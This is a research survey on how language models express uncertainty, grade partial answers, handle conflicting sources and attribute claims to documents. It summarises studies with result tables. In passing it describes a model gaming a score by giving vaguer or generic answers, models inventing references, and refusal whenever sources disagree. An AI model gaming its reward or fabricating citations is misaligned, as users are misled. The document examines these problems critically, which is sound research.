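If any correct answer earned full credit, a model could always raise its score by being vaguer. For example, "in the twentieth century" is nearly always a correct answer to the question of when a jet pilot was born. The first row of the table shows how misleading accuracy can be: reducing the smallest model's dates to centuries raised its accuracy from 14% to 87%, but its score was barely above that of a model that declines every question.

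A score that penalizes lost detail removes most of this incentive. Under Ellinger and Groh's rule, a correct century still earns 0.18, even if the question makes the century obvious. Yona, Aharoni and Geva acknowledge the same weakness in GRANOLA, where a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Both scores measure how specific an answer is without subtracting what someone could infer from the question alone.

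Ellinger and Groh also tested generic answers such as "an author", which need no knowledge of the subject. These beat the answers of every model, trained or untrained, more often than they lost to them. This is because a generic answer is nearly always correct and the preference rule ranks it above any wrong answer, while the fine-tuned models were right on only 36% to 53% of these questions. Using such a rule as a reward would therefore train models to give generic answers.

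*InFact* (2025) instead describes training that discourages needlessly vague answers. When a model gives a correct but coarse answer, the training target is a more detailed correct answer, and when the model is wrong, the target is an abstention. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 64.2 for informativeness on GRANOLA questions with this training stage, compared with 57.4 without it. But the added detail comes from an answer key, so the model may not know it, and Becker and colleagues warn that training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess.

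### Marking doubt inside a long answer

In a biography, a model can also keep its level of detail and admit doubt about particular facts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LoGU*, trained models to do this. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a long answer, and GPT-4o splits it into claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. GPT-4o checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia or a web search.
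3. It rewrites some of the false claims as specific doubts. A wrong birth date becomes "I am not sure when she was born."
4. It joins the claims into a fluent answer, which becomes a training example.

Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to express doubt, but not always about the right things. The researchers therefore also made bad examples, in which they turned the true claims into doubts and left the false ones unchanged. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely. The pairs ranked the good version above the original answer and the original above the bad version.

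The table shows the average number of claims per answer for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. LongFact's questions cover 38 topics, and WildHallu's are about subjects that came up in real conversations with chatbots.

| Test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 17.7 | 27.9 | not counted |
| | LoGU | 12.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| LongFact | None | 28.4 | 4.6 | not counted |
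| | LoGU | 21.8 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| WildHallu | None | 20.8 | 8.3 | not counted |
| | LoGU | 18.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

On biographies, the model avoided about 21 errors and lost 5 correct claims. But it expressed only 6 doubts, so it left out most of the errors without any note to the reader. On LongFact, it avoided 2.5 errors and lost 6.6 correct claims, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than two and a half times as much harm as a correct claim does good.

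Many of the doubts were misplaced. Yang and colleagues turned each one into a short question, put it to the model, and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. In biographies, 81% of the doubts were justified, but on LongFact only 55% were, and the rest concerned facts that the model could recall. Results were worse when the preference pairs came from a different model's answers, as one would expect if models differ in what they don't know.

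Models that were only prompted expressed vaguer doubts, such as having no detailed information about someone's early life, and their doubts were often misplaced. *UNCLE* (2025), a follow-up benchmark, prompted models to express uncertainty about anything they were unsure of. In long answers, the accuracy of their doubts was 14% for GPT-4 and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now old models.

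Human raters found LoGU's answers most helpful when the training examples were designed to express doubt in 20% of their claims, and less helpful and less fluent when the target was 60%. Raters said that a well-placed doubt drew attention to an essential fact that the answer lacked, such as a birth date.

### Deleting a claim or making it coarser

A third way to treat a doubtful claim in a long answer is to replace it with a less specific one. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, give the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which stated in 2023 that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Alphabet, Google's parent company, then lost roughly $100 billion in market value. The less specific claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets was true.

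The method works on a finished answer. The model splits the answer into claims and rates its confidence in each. For every claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. It keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and then rewrites the answer.

To measure how much information survives, they estimate how far a claim narrows down the possible subjects. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in "born in London" is

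1 - log(20,313)/log(12,352,844), or about 0.39,

and for "born in England" it is about 0.28. Replacing London with England therefore keeps about 70% of the information in the claim, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

Goren and colleagues tested five models and averaged the error rate over different amounts of retained information. Replacing doubtful claims with coarser ones, rather than deleting them, lowered this average by 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact. Much of the gain came from allowing a rewrite at all. When the model could revise each doubtful claim freely, without a series of coarser versions, the average was within about 8% of the full method's.

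Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, using 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to LongFact questions. A supported claim scored 1 at full detail and 0.6 in coarser form, an omitted claim scored 0, and an unsupported claim scored −1.

| Treatment of the draft | Average score per claim |
|---|---|
| Keep or withhold the whole answer | 0.607 |
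| No change | 0.846 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.902 |
| Make doubtful claims coarser, or delete them | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers was worse than doing nothing, because it discarded more than 4,000 claims, most of them sound. Nearly all of the improvement came from withholding single claims instead of whole answers. Coarser wording added only 0.011, and the scores imply that it affected about 260 claims. It had little left to fix, because the draft was already 92% supported.

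Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, built the selection into training. Their models write out their reasoning, label each step as reliable or unreliable, and base the final answer on the reliable steps. To make training examples, the researchers labeled steps by checking them against web search results and had GPT-5 remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. On five sets of long answers, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 65.6 out of 100 before training and 70.6 after. Training the model to abstain lowered the score to 30.2.

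That last comparison is less damning than it looks, because the score combines the number of supported claims with their share of all claims, so an abstention always earns 0. The all-or-nothing factuality reward, which scored 65.8, is a fairer comparison because that method also produces full answers.

### Rewards for individual claims

A reward could score each claim instead of relying on rewritten examples. The three-level reward extends easily to the admissions question because the student has listed the parts, but a biography has no such list. If every admission of doubt earned 0.75, a model could raise its score without limit by adding more of them. If they earned 0, the reward wouldn't encourage the model to include them, which is also a weakness of the all-or-nothing reward.

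*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first lists the correct facts that the original model reliably expresses about a subject. The reward then depends on how many of those facts the answer covers and how truthful its claims are. This discourages the model from omitting those facts, but doesn't reward it for pointing out a gap in its knowledge.

Other methods reward supported claims without such a list. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues proposed a reward whose main term is S/(1 + T), where T is the number of claims and S is the number that search results support. A biography with nine supported claims out of ten scores 9/11, or 0.82. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims raises the score to 19/21, or 0.90, without correcting the error.

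Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found this kind of filler in 36% of the biographies from a model trained with that reward. But filler was about as common with every method that produced long answers, so the reward may have preserved it more than created it. The researchers retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with five factuality methods, three of which score claims in long answers, and tested them all the same way. Apart from one small gain and one result that came from extremely short answers, no method significantly improved on the model before retraining. Because they used less training than the original papers, in one case a tenth as much, this is weak evidence that the methods can't work, but better evidence that their published gains depend heavily on the test.

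Claim-level feedback can also come from mathematics, where a program can check a solution's final answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence in each step of its solution. They combined these numbers into one confidence for the whole solution and rewarded it with the same formula as RLCR, so no one had to label the steps.

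Taking the minimum of the step confidences worked better than multiplying them. The AUROC for single steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79 with the minimum, and to 0.74 with the product. If a wrong solution has ten steps at 80% each, the product is already down to 11%, so training does little to lower the model's confidence in the faulty step. With the minimum, the overall confidence is 11% only if the confidence in some step is that low.

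This doesn't carry over easily to biographies. A wrong step in a mathematical solution usually makes the final answer wrong, so checking that answer gives information about every step. A biography has no final answer to check, and a wrong birth year doesn't affect the accuracy of the rest.

### How reliably anyone can grade a partial answer

The main objection to these methods is that most of them need a grader that can assess parts of an answer. A reward or benchmark is only as good as its labels, and partly right answers are harder to label than right ones.

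In Mohammadi's pilot, deciding whether a reply answers a part was easy, but deciding whether it slightly overstates the source was hard for both him and the judge. He labeled three samples of 30 parts by hand without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first, he and the judge agreed on 28 parts, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but the rules did not yet have a category for a correct answer with an unsupported claim added. Once he introduced that category, kappa fell to 0.45. After he clarified the rules, it was 0.52, or 0.61 with a stronger judge. Some of the disagreements were his own mistakes.

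He also had two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, score the same replies. Each cell lists their results in that order.

| Model and prompt | Parts handled correctly | Covered parts with an added claim | Uncovered parts with a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no instruction | 54% / 30% | 25% / 56% | 71% / 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 44% / 32% | 26% / 41% | 90% / 93% |
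| Claude Haiku 4.5, with instruction | 99% / 90% | 2% / 17% | 0% / 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 87% / 81% | 8% / 19% | 6% / 9% |

With no instruction, Claude handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama according to the weaker judge, but the two were indistinguishable according to the stronger one. The weaker judge was also grading its own answers, though it was lenient toward Llama as well. The pilot's main finding, that the instruction has a large effect, holds under both judges. However, both judges come from the same model family, and the only human labels are from the person who wrote the rules.

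RAGAS faithfulness, an off-the-shelf metric, did worse. It measures the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports. It counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported, which lowered the model's score for declining correctly.

Larger projects have similar trouble. When Ellinger and Groh asked two people which of two answers was more specific, the two people agreed on 68% of 200 pairs, with a kappa of 0.55. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims, and the labels matched on 78%, with a kappa of 0.50. Where the labels matched, the automatic checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The checker treats a claim as unsupported if its search finds no evidence, even if the claim is true. A reward based on the checker's labels would often penalize a model for stating a true fact that is hard to find online.

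## What a model should say when its sources disagree

A partial answer suits a question when some of the information needed to answer it is missing. In the admissions example, the assistant instead has two conflicting answers, because the web page and the handbook disagree on whether the minimum English score is 6.5 or 7.0.

### Conflict and ignorance

Suppose two assistants both tell a user there is a 50% chance that the minimum score is 6.5. One has no documents and knows only that universities often require either 6.5 or 7.0. The other has four current university pages, two listing 6.5 and two listing 7.0. The assistant with documents can also name the pages and point out that a 7.0 satisfies all of them, while the other can only suggest looking the requirement up.

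*Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) measures vacuity, a lack of evidence, separately from dissonance, a balance of evidence for incompatible answers. Suppose there are two options, and we count the documents that support each. Counts of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give even odds, but (1, 1) has high vacuity and (50, 50) has high dissonance. If the odds follow the counts, one more document in favor of an option raises its probability from 50% to 67% in the first case, but only to 50.5% in the second. Another search is therefore a good response to a lack of evidence, but a poor one to a well-documented dispute.

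Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical method of combining evidence, makes a similar distinction. As *InfoGatherer* (2026) explains, evidence that doesn't favor any answer puts its weight on the whole set of possible answers. Conflict, K, is the weight that two sources put on incompatible answers. Suppose the web page puts 0.9 on 6.5, the handbook puts 0.9 on 7.0, and each leaves 0.1 on the whole set. K is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which leaves 0.09 for each score and 0.01 for the whole set. The standard rule divides these by 1 - K, which gives 0.47 for each score and 0.05 for the whole set. These results show that the two scores are equally supported, but not that the sources strongly disagreed. *InfoGatherer* therefore recommends tracking K separately.

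*EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead has a setting that controls how much of the conflict counts as general uncertainty. High values make a system more likely to decline to answer or acknowledge the conflict, and low values allow more decisive answers. But a single total for uncertainty doesn't show whether the system should report two answers or say it has none. To decide between these, the system would also need the average conflict between pairs of sources, which *EvidentialRAG* calculates only as a diagnostic.

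### Why a single reference answer can't reward a report

Suppose the web page gives a score of 6.5, the handbook gives 7.0, and the assistant considers both equally likely. The answer key gives 7.0. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the assistant can expect to earn 0.5 on average by naming either score. If it instead reports what each source gives, a strict grader would mark the reply wrong. A grader with three levels could count the reply as an abstention, but it would then earn no more than "I don't know". A lenient grader could accept any reply that contains 7.0, but it would also accept a list of every half-point from 5.0 to 9.0 from a model with no documents. None of these graders checks whether the reply matches the documents. Questions with no settled answer, such as whether fasting helps people with diabetes, have no answer key.

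*DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models given search results, in part with the lenient rule, under which a response passes if it contains the right answer. When asked for the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, one model gave the correct date, April 4, 2017, but then added that the season came out on May 30, a date from a mistaken source. That response passes under the lenient rule, so the researchers also judged whether each response handled the disagreement between sources properly.

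An experiment with very small models shows how a reward for outcomes can change a hedge. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest but fails 20% of the time by bad luck. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures with the key, the correct probability that the lock has changed is

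0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k),

or 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The models chose the hammer with probabilities of 22% and 56%, close to these values. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, the probabilities were 10% and 77%. The models now made the better choice more often, but their probabilities no longer reflected the strength of the evidence. These were actions in a game, not sentences for a reader, but a reward for matching one answer gives a language model the same incentive to commit.

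### When documents contradict each other

A model with two contradictory documents can choose one answer, decline to answer, or report both answers with their sources. Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the documents disagree. They collected 458 search queries, with about nine Google results each, and expert annotators identified the type of disagreement. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in reasoning mode, gave the expected response with an ordinary prompt, after predicting the type of disagreement, and after being told the true type.

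| Search results | Expected response | Ordinary prompt | Predicted type | True type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Different but compatible answers | Combine them | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated or false sources | Prefer the newer source, ignore the false one | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Summarize each side neutrally | 36% | 73% | 88% |

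The last row suggests that the model can describe a debate well but often doesn't unless it has first identified one. When it failed there, it gave only one viewpoint or strongly favored one. It also often hedged or listed alternatives unnecessarily when the sources agreed or when one was merely out of date. An instruction to present both sides of everything would probably make it do this more often.

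Declining is not an expected response for any of these types. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing whenever sources disagree is no better than answering with false confidence, because a carefully scoped answer is often possible. It says a model should refuse only when its documents cannot support an answer. *EvidentialRAG* gives declining a larger role and recommends cautious settings where safety is critical. A pharmacy chatbot with two leaflets that list different maximum doses should certainly not choose between them, but the pharmacist who takes over would still want to see both figures.

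The case for choosing one source is strongest when the other is wrong. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models a text and facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements about how things are related. On questions that either source could answer alone, GPT-5.1 scored 90 out of 100 when both were correct, 68 when the text was false and 47 when the graph was false. To improve accuracy, the researchers had models list every plausible answer with an explanation, then choose one. On questions that required both sources and included misleading graph facts, this raised GPT-4o's score by 20% compared with a prompt that only accounted for possible conflict. A reader would want a report close to that list, but the test scores only the final choice.

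Biswas and Uzuner (2026), in *Contradiction to Consensus*, prefer to show the disagreement. Their fact-checking system searches Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google for evidence on a claim and its negation. It displays how confident a model is in the verdict it reaches using each source.

A model still has to recognize the type of conflict to choose the right response. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test with newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type correctly in 70% of cases, and 11 cheaper models built for classification scored between 50% and 67%. They also planted a false answer in one source for each of 96 queries whose sources had agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognized misinformation in only 52% of these queries.

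It is also unclear how much a predicted type improves the answer. According to one automated judge, predicted types raised the share of answers that followed the expected behavior from 88% to 92%. According to another, the share changed from 91% to 90%, which could be due to chance. True types helped according to both judges, so better classification would be useful.

### Reports written from contradictory passages

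Long answers need a measure that can detect when sources disagree about a single claim. Earlier measures such as FActScore treat all the documents as one body of evidence and count a claim as supported if any document supports it, so a one-sided report can get a perfect score. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares each claim with each document separately. Its main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts, so lower is better.

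A model can avoid the penalty by wording its claim carefully. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two describe exceptions for severe allergies. "Everyone should get vaccinated" conflicts with the second pair. "Vaccination is recommended, with exceptions for severe allergies" avoids the conflict because each document supports at least part of it.

The researchers took 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and gave three models passages with opposing answers. The models had to write a three-paragraph report on the main subject of each question. One prompt did not mention disagreement, another briefly told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules, such as naming sources and pointing out conflicts. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

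| Model | No guidance | Brief guidance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

Instructions barely changed the score, but this is not strong evidence that models keep taking sides, because the scoring may penalize balanced reports. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the program may split the sentence into two claims, each of which other documents contradict. The report would then score badly for doing what the detailed rules require. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the poor results with those rules. They call the experiment suggestive, and it doesn't show that half of the reports were one-sided.

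The feedback was more clearly useful when models could revise their answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the researchers told models which of their claims conflicted and had them answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% for a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence. Three other models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 percentage points. These results show that pointing out a conflict can help a model choose an answer, but because each question had a single correct answer, they don't show that the model will tell the reader about the conflict.

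### When a document contradicts what the model remembers

When a document conflicts with a model's parametric knowledge, the reader can inspect only the document. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names a former officeholder. A model asked who held the office according to the passage should follow the passage, even if it remembers a newer name. But if the question is who holds the office today, copying the name from the passage is faithful to the passage but wrong.

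This example supports choosing a source according to the question. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) also favors choosing, and proposes that a model use reliable documents but keep correct memories when retrieval is unreliable. Declining is appropriate when neither source is usable. Huang describes Contrastive Decoding with Abstention, which combines a model's predictions from memory, from the document and from a prompt to abstain. The method gives more weight to abstaining when confidence in the other two predictions is low.

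The remaining option is to give both answers. *DisentQA* (2022) trained a model to give one answer from a supplied passage and another from memory. When the passage had been altered to contradict the facts, the two answers were identical only 18% of the time. But when the passage was empty or irrelevant, a version trained without unanswerable passages gave identical answers more than 99% of the time, so it attributed answers to passages that could not have contained them. Giving both answers is useful only if the model can correctly identify the source of each.

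*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when it makes that choice. Its prompts repeated the same false claim but varied how authoritative it sounded. One prompt said "The grass is definitely purple", and another called this an unverified rumor. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters followed the false claim in about 90% of the authoritative prompts and 14% of the doubtful ones.

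To find the cause, the researchers first used true claims, for which the prompt and the model's memory agree. They subtracted the average internal activity for doubtful wording from the average for authoritative wording. The difference gives an "authority direction". They then took matching pairs of prompts with false claims and swapped only the activity along this direction. For a doubtful prompt, the change was

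h′ = h + (z_high - z_low) × s,

where h is the original activity, s is the direction, and z is the amount of activity along it in each prompt. They did this in eight layers, and also made the reverse change to the authoritative prompt.

The swaps closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in a Llama model and 30% in an OLMo model. These percentages add together the effects of swapping each way, so the average swap moved the model's choices by half as much, or 15% to 34% of the gap. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. The direction is therefore one cause of the model's choice, but it explains only part of the gap.

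A direction learned from questions about colors closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, while one learned from questions about materials closed 57%. Such a direction therefore doesn't work as a general way to control how much a model relies on a claim either. In another test, on facts about countries, authoritative wording changed the model's choices by 45 percentage points. Adding redundant statements to the prompt cut this to 12 points, although the two wordings could still be told apart almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. That activity can thus reflect how authoritative a claim sounds without determining the model's choice. Authoritative wording is also weak evidence, since anyone can use it.

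### When a newer document replaces an older one

Two documents can give different figures that were both correct when written. In an example from Cattan and colleagues, 258 people had visited the International Space Station by May 2022, and 279 by March 2024. They prefer a response that gives the newer figure and may mention the older one with its date. Presenting the two as rival estimates would be a mistake. OpenAI likewise favors the recent estimate in its example about the population of Paraguay. Declining to answer makes sense mainly when the model can't tell which document is newer and the difference matters.

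Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, compared how models respond to dates and other cues. They generated series of 16 risk readings and had seven open models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, predict whether a future reading would be high or low. Each prompt contained two pieces of evidence that pointed to opposite answers, and exactly one was right. The researchers ran 2,000 cases for each of four kinds of conflict:

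- Numbers and a written summary covered the same period, with no hint about which to trust. The Qwen models favored the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text.
- Numbers and text had different timestamps, and the newer source was always right. The models chose correctly much more often and more consistently.
- One source was marked as unreliable, either by a note that the text came from incomplete or corrupted observations or by the removal of half the numbers. Accuracy fell further than it did with timestamps.
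- A forecasting tool contradicted the observations, although the prompt stated that it had analyzed those same observations. The Qwen and Gemma models often scored near zero when the observations came before the forecast.

In all four settings, evidence later in the prompt generally had more influence, but its position is a poor reason to trust it. The difference between recency and reliability is less conclusive than it looks. A series with half its values missing still contains eight readings with a visible trend, so a model that follows it isn't clearly ignoring a warning. The newer source was also always right, so the experiment can't show whether models would follow a newer source that was wrong. The models had to answer "high" or "low", so they couldn't report the disagreement.

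With real web pages, by contrast, Khatri and colleagues found that removing all publication dates from the search results, or adding a ranking by date, did not significantly change how accurately 11 models identified types of conflict. The models seemed to recognize old information from phrases such as "former" or "as of". An old admissions page that gives 6.5 without such a phrase may offer no clue to its age except its publication date, which these models appear to use little.

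### Training models to weigh or report conflicts

Most conflict-aware training teaches a model to choose between sources. *Parameters vs. Context* derives its training signals from debates, using the right and wrong answers that arise and the points at which an answer changes. It warns that this kind of fine-tuning can make a model's answers empty or incomplete, and adds a correction. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to help a model combine its memory with retrieved text. It does not establish how the model's reliance on memory changes when four of five retrieved results are wrong instead of one.

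A reward for reporting conflicts might not be enough on its own. In the puzzle experiment, the model did not learn to use the hammer in any of the 90 training runs where it tried the hammer in 1 in 232 relevant decisions or fewer, because it almost never earned the reward. With four to eight times as much training, it did learn in most runs at the 1-in-232 rate. If a language model rarely reports disagreement, developers would probably need to show it examples first.

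Mishra and colleagues provide such examples. In each training target, the model first judges whether each document supports an answer, partially supports it or is irrelevant. It then names the type of conflict, using the categories of Cattan and colleagues, and finally writes an answer with citations or a fixed refusal. The targets include the "partially supports" label because a model that can only label documents useful or useless refuses whenever no single document settles the question.

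They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others. The table averages the results over the four models and two prompts, one detailed and one only 40 words long. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when the documents can't support an answer | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Responding as the type of conflict requires | 0.74 | 0.79 |
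| Adopting the correct answer, where there is one | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The models improved by far the most at deciding whether to answer. They improved much less at responding to conflicts between sources, the measure on which the automated judges agreed least with people (a kappa of 0.41). Telling the fine-tuned models the true type of conflict raised their score on this measure by only 0.013, so misidentifying the type doesn't seem to be their main problem.

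The training also made citation more dependable. With the short prompt, which doesn't mention citations, at most 11% of the untuned models' claims were both supported and cited, compared with about 80% or more after training. With the detailed prompt, the untuned models already reached 62% to 85%. The training therefore lets developers get citations without lengthy instructions, but the outputs are about ten times as long as those of a model trained on answers alone.

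### Weak sources and equal standing

Reporting both sides can make a bad source look as good as a reliable one. If an assistant gives one sentence to a national statistics office and one to an anonymous post, a reader may conclude that the question is unsettled. Extra sources can mislead models too. On LIAR, a set of political claims, Biswas and Uzuner found that all five of their models were less accurate with evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed and Google combined than with Google alone. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 42% to 32%.

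Supporters of reporting can reply that a model can attribute claims to their sources without giving them equal weight. Cattan and colleagues would have a model ignore false sources and present only authoritative perspectives on disputed questions. An answer can also start with the better-supported figure and explain why the other is doubtful. This reply works only if models can judge sources well enough.

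Language models have some ability to weigh sources by credibility. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models with invented sources and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. Schuster's correction reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Repetition is a problem in practice because several retrieved pages may all derive from one article, as Huang notes. Any method that only counts documents on each side would treat the copies as independent evidence, including a second ConflictScore measure based on the ratio of contradicting to supporting documents.

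Explicit information about sources has so far helped only a little. Huang cites an experiment in which labels identifying each passage's source raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. When Liu and colleagues had a model rate the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers, accuracy rose from 85.03% to 85.19%.

These results are a reason to weigh sources cautiously, and they strengthen the case for showing the reader the position the model rejects. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and only importing and selling it are banned. After feedback about the conflict, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative documents described chewing gum as illegal. A reply that named both positions and their sources would still have contained the right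 answer, and the reader could have checked it against the law.

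## Saying where a claim came from

A model can fairly easily name the sources on each side of a dispute when they are documents in the prompt, because it can copy their titles. But much of what a model states comes from its weights, which contain no list of sources. When users ask for references anyway, models often invent them. *CITE PRETRAIN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies of chatbots in which 86% to 91% of such references were fabricated.

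### How training discards the source

During pretraining, every prediction adjusts the same weights, whichever document the text came from. The model has to predict a document's name only if the name appears in the text. If thousands of pages describe Berlin as the capital of Germany, they all strengthen the same association, and no single page is the source of what the model learns. According to *NanoKnow* (2026), finding where in its training data a model learned a fact is an open research question.

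A reward for correct answers doesn't restore the missing information, because it is the same whether the model read, remembered or guessed the answer. The evidence so far suggests that such training doesn't improve citations as a side effect either. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compares three search agents, trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, with the models they started from. It estimates how often each one attaches a citation to an answer that didn't come from the cited passage. In 11 of 12 comparisons the training made no significant difference, and in the other it raised the rate by 3 percentage points.

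### Supporting and causal citations

A citation supports a claim if the cited document contains evidence for it, and is causal if the model made the claim because of that document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that can already answer correctly without a document may cite one that gives the same answer. The citation is correct, but the document had no effect on the answer.

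In the admissions example, suppose the assistant remembers a minimum English score of 6.5, and the current web page in its prompt gives the same figure. If the assistant answers "6.5" and cites the page, a tester could check whether the answer came from the page by changing the page's figure to 7.0 and asking again. If the answer changes to 7.0, it came from the page. If the assistant still answers "6.5" and cites the page, the figure came from memory. In that case, if the university later raises its requirement, applicants will get an outdated score with an official-looking source.

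A citation can also identify the text that led a model to a claim even though that text doesn't support the claim. In Mohammadi's pilot study, for example, a model dropped the "most" from "most programmes require 6.5".

### Attaching an identifier to every document

One remedy is to put the missing information into the training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 100,000 short documents, each with an identifier. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite the document that contained the answer. The documents listed facts about invented people, and each identifier combined the first three letters of their surnames, so a document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston was "bro-goo-aus-joh". The fine-tuning questions covered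 half of the documents. The test used the other half, so the model had to cite documents that were in its pretraining data but that it had not been fine-tuned to cite.

The model cited the test documents poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. The researchers think the model had linked the identifier to the document as a whole, whereas each question concerned a single fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 89% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47% of those, so it gave both the right answer and the right source for about 42% of all questions.

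Training also had to include several copies of each document, with the sentences in different orders. Language models are bad at recalling a fact that appears in only one form or position in their training data. Ordinary pretraining uses so much text that many facts are repeated, but a small experiment has to create the repetition. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations, while shuffling the sentences within a document improved both. Shuffling probably helps because it changes everything around a fact except the identifier.

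Because the identifiers included surnames, the model could have guessed them from the question. But for questions about different people with the same surname, the model's ten most likely identifiers hardly overlapped. With random eight-digit identifiers, it still cited the right document for 40% of its correct answers.

Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The test was also easier than real citation in one respect, because every fact appeared in exactly one document and so had a single correct source.

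### Active indexing on real documents

Huang and colleagues extended this approach to real text. They trained Qwen models on 390 million tokens from Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented documents that the models could not have seen before. The identifiers were the documents' titles. "Passive indexing" simply adds the title at the end of each passage. "Active indexing" also gives the model two kinds of practice, which other language models write:

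- In the forward direction, a question names a document and asks about something in it, so the model learns to recall facts from a title.
- In the backward direction, a question draws on two to four documents and the answer cites a title for each claim, so the model learns to recall titles from facts.

This practice added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the original text. The table shows the share of correct citations for the 7-billion-parameter model and for GPT-4.1 with three examples in its prompt.

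| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Title after every fact | 20.5% | 11.2% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

Repeating the identifier worked on synthetic biographies but barely helped with real documents. Active indexing worked much better, but at least two-thirds of its citations were still wrong. The last two columns may slightly understate its accuracy, because they count only the reference document as correct, even if another document supports the answer. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is uneven, because that model was not trained on these titles and the researchers could not restrict it to valid ones. All the models did relatively well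 on Wikipedia, where the title is often the name of the person or thing in question.

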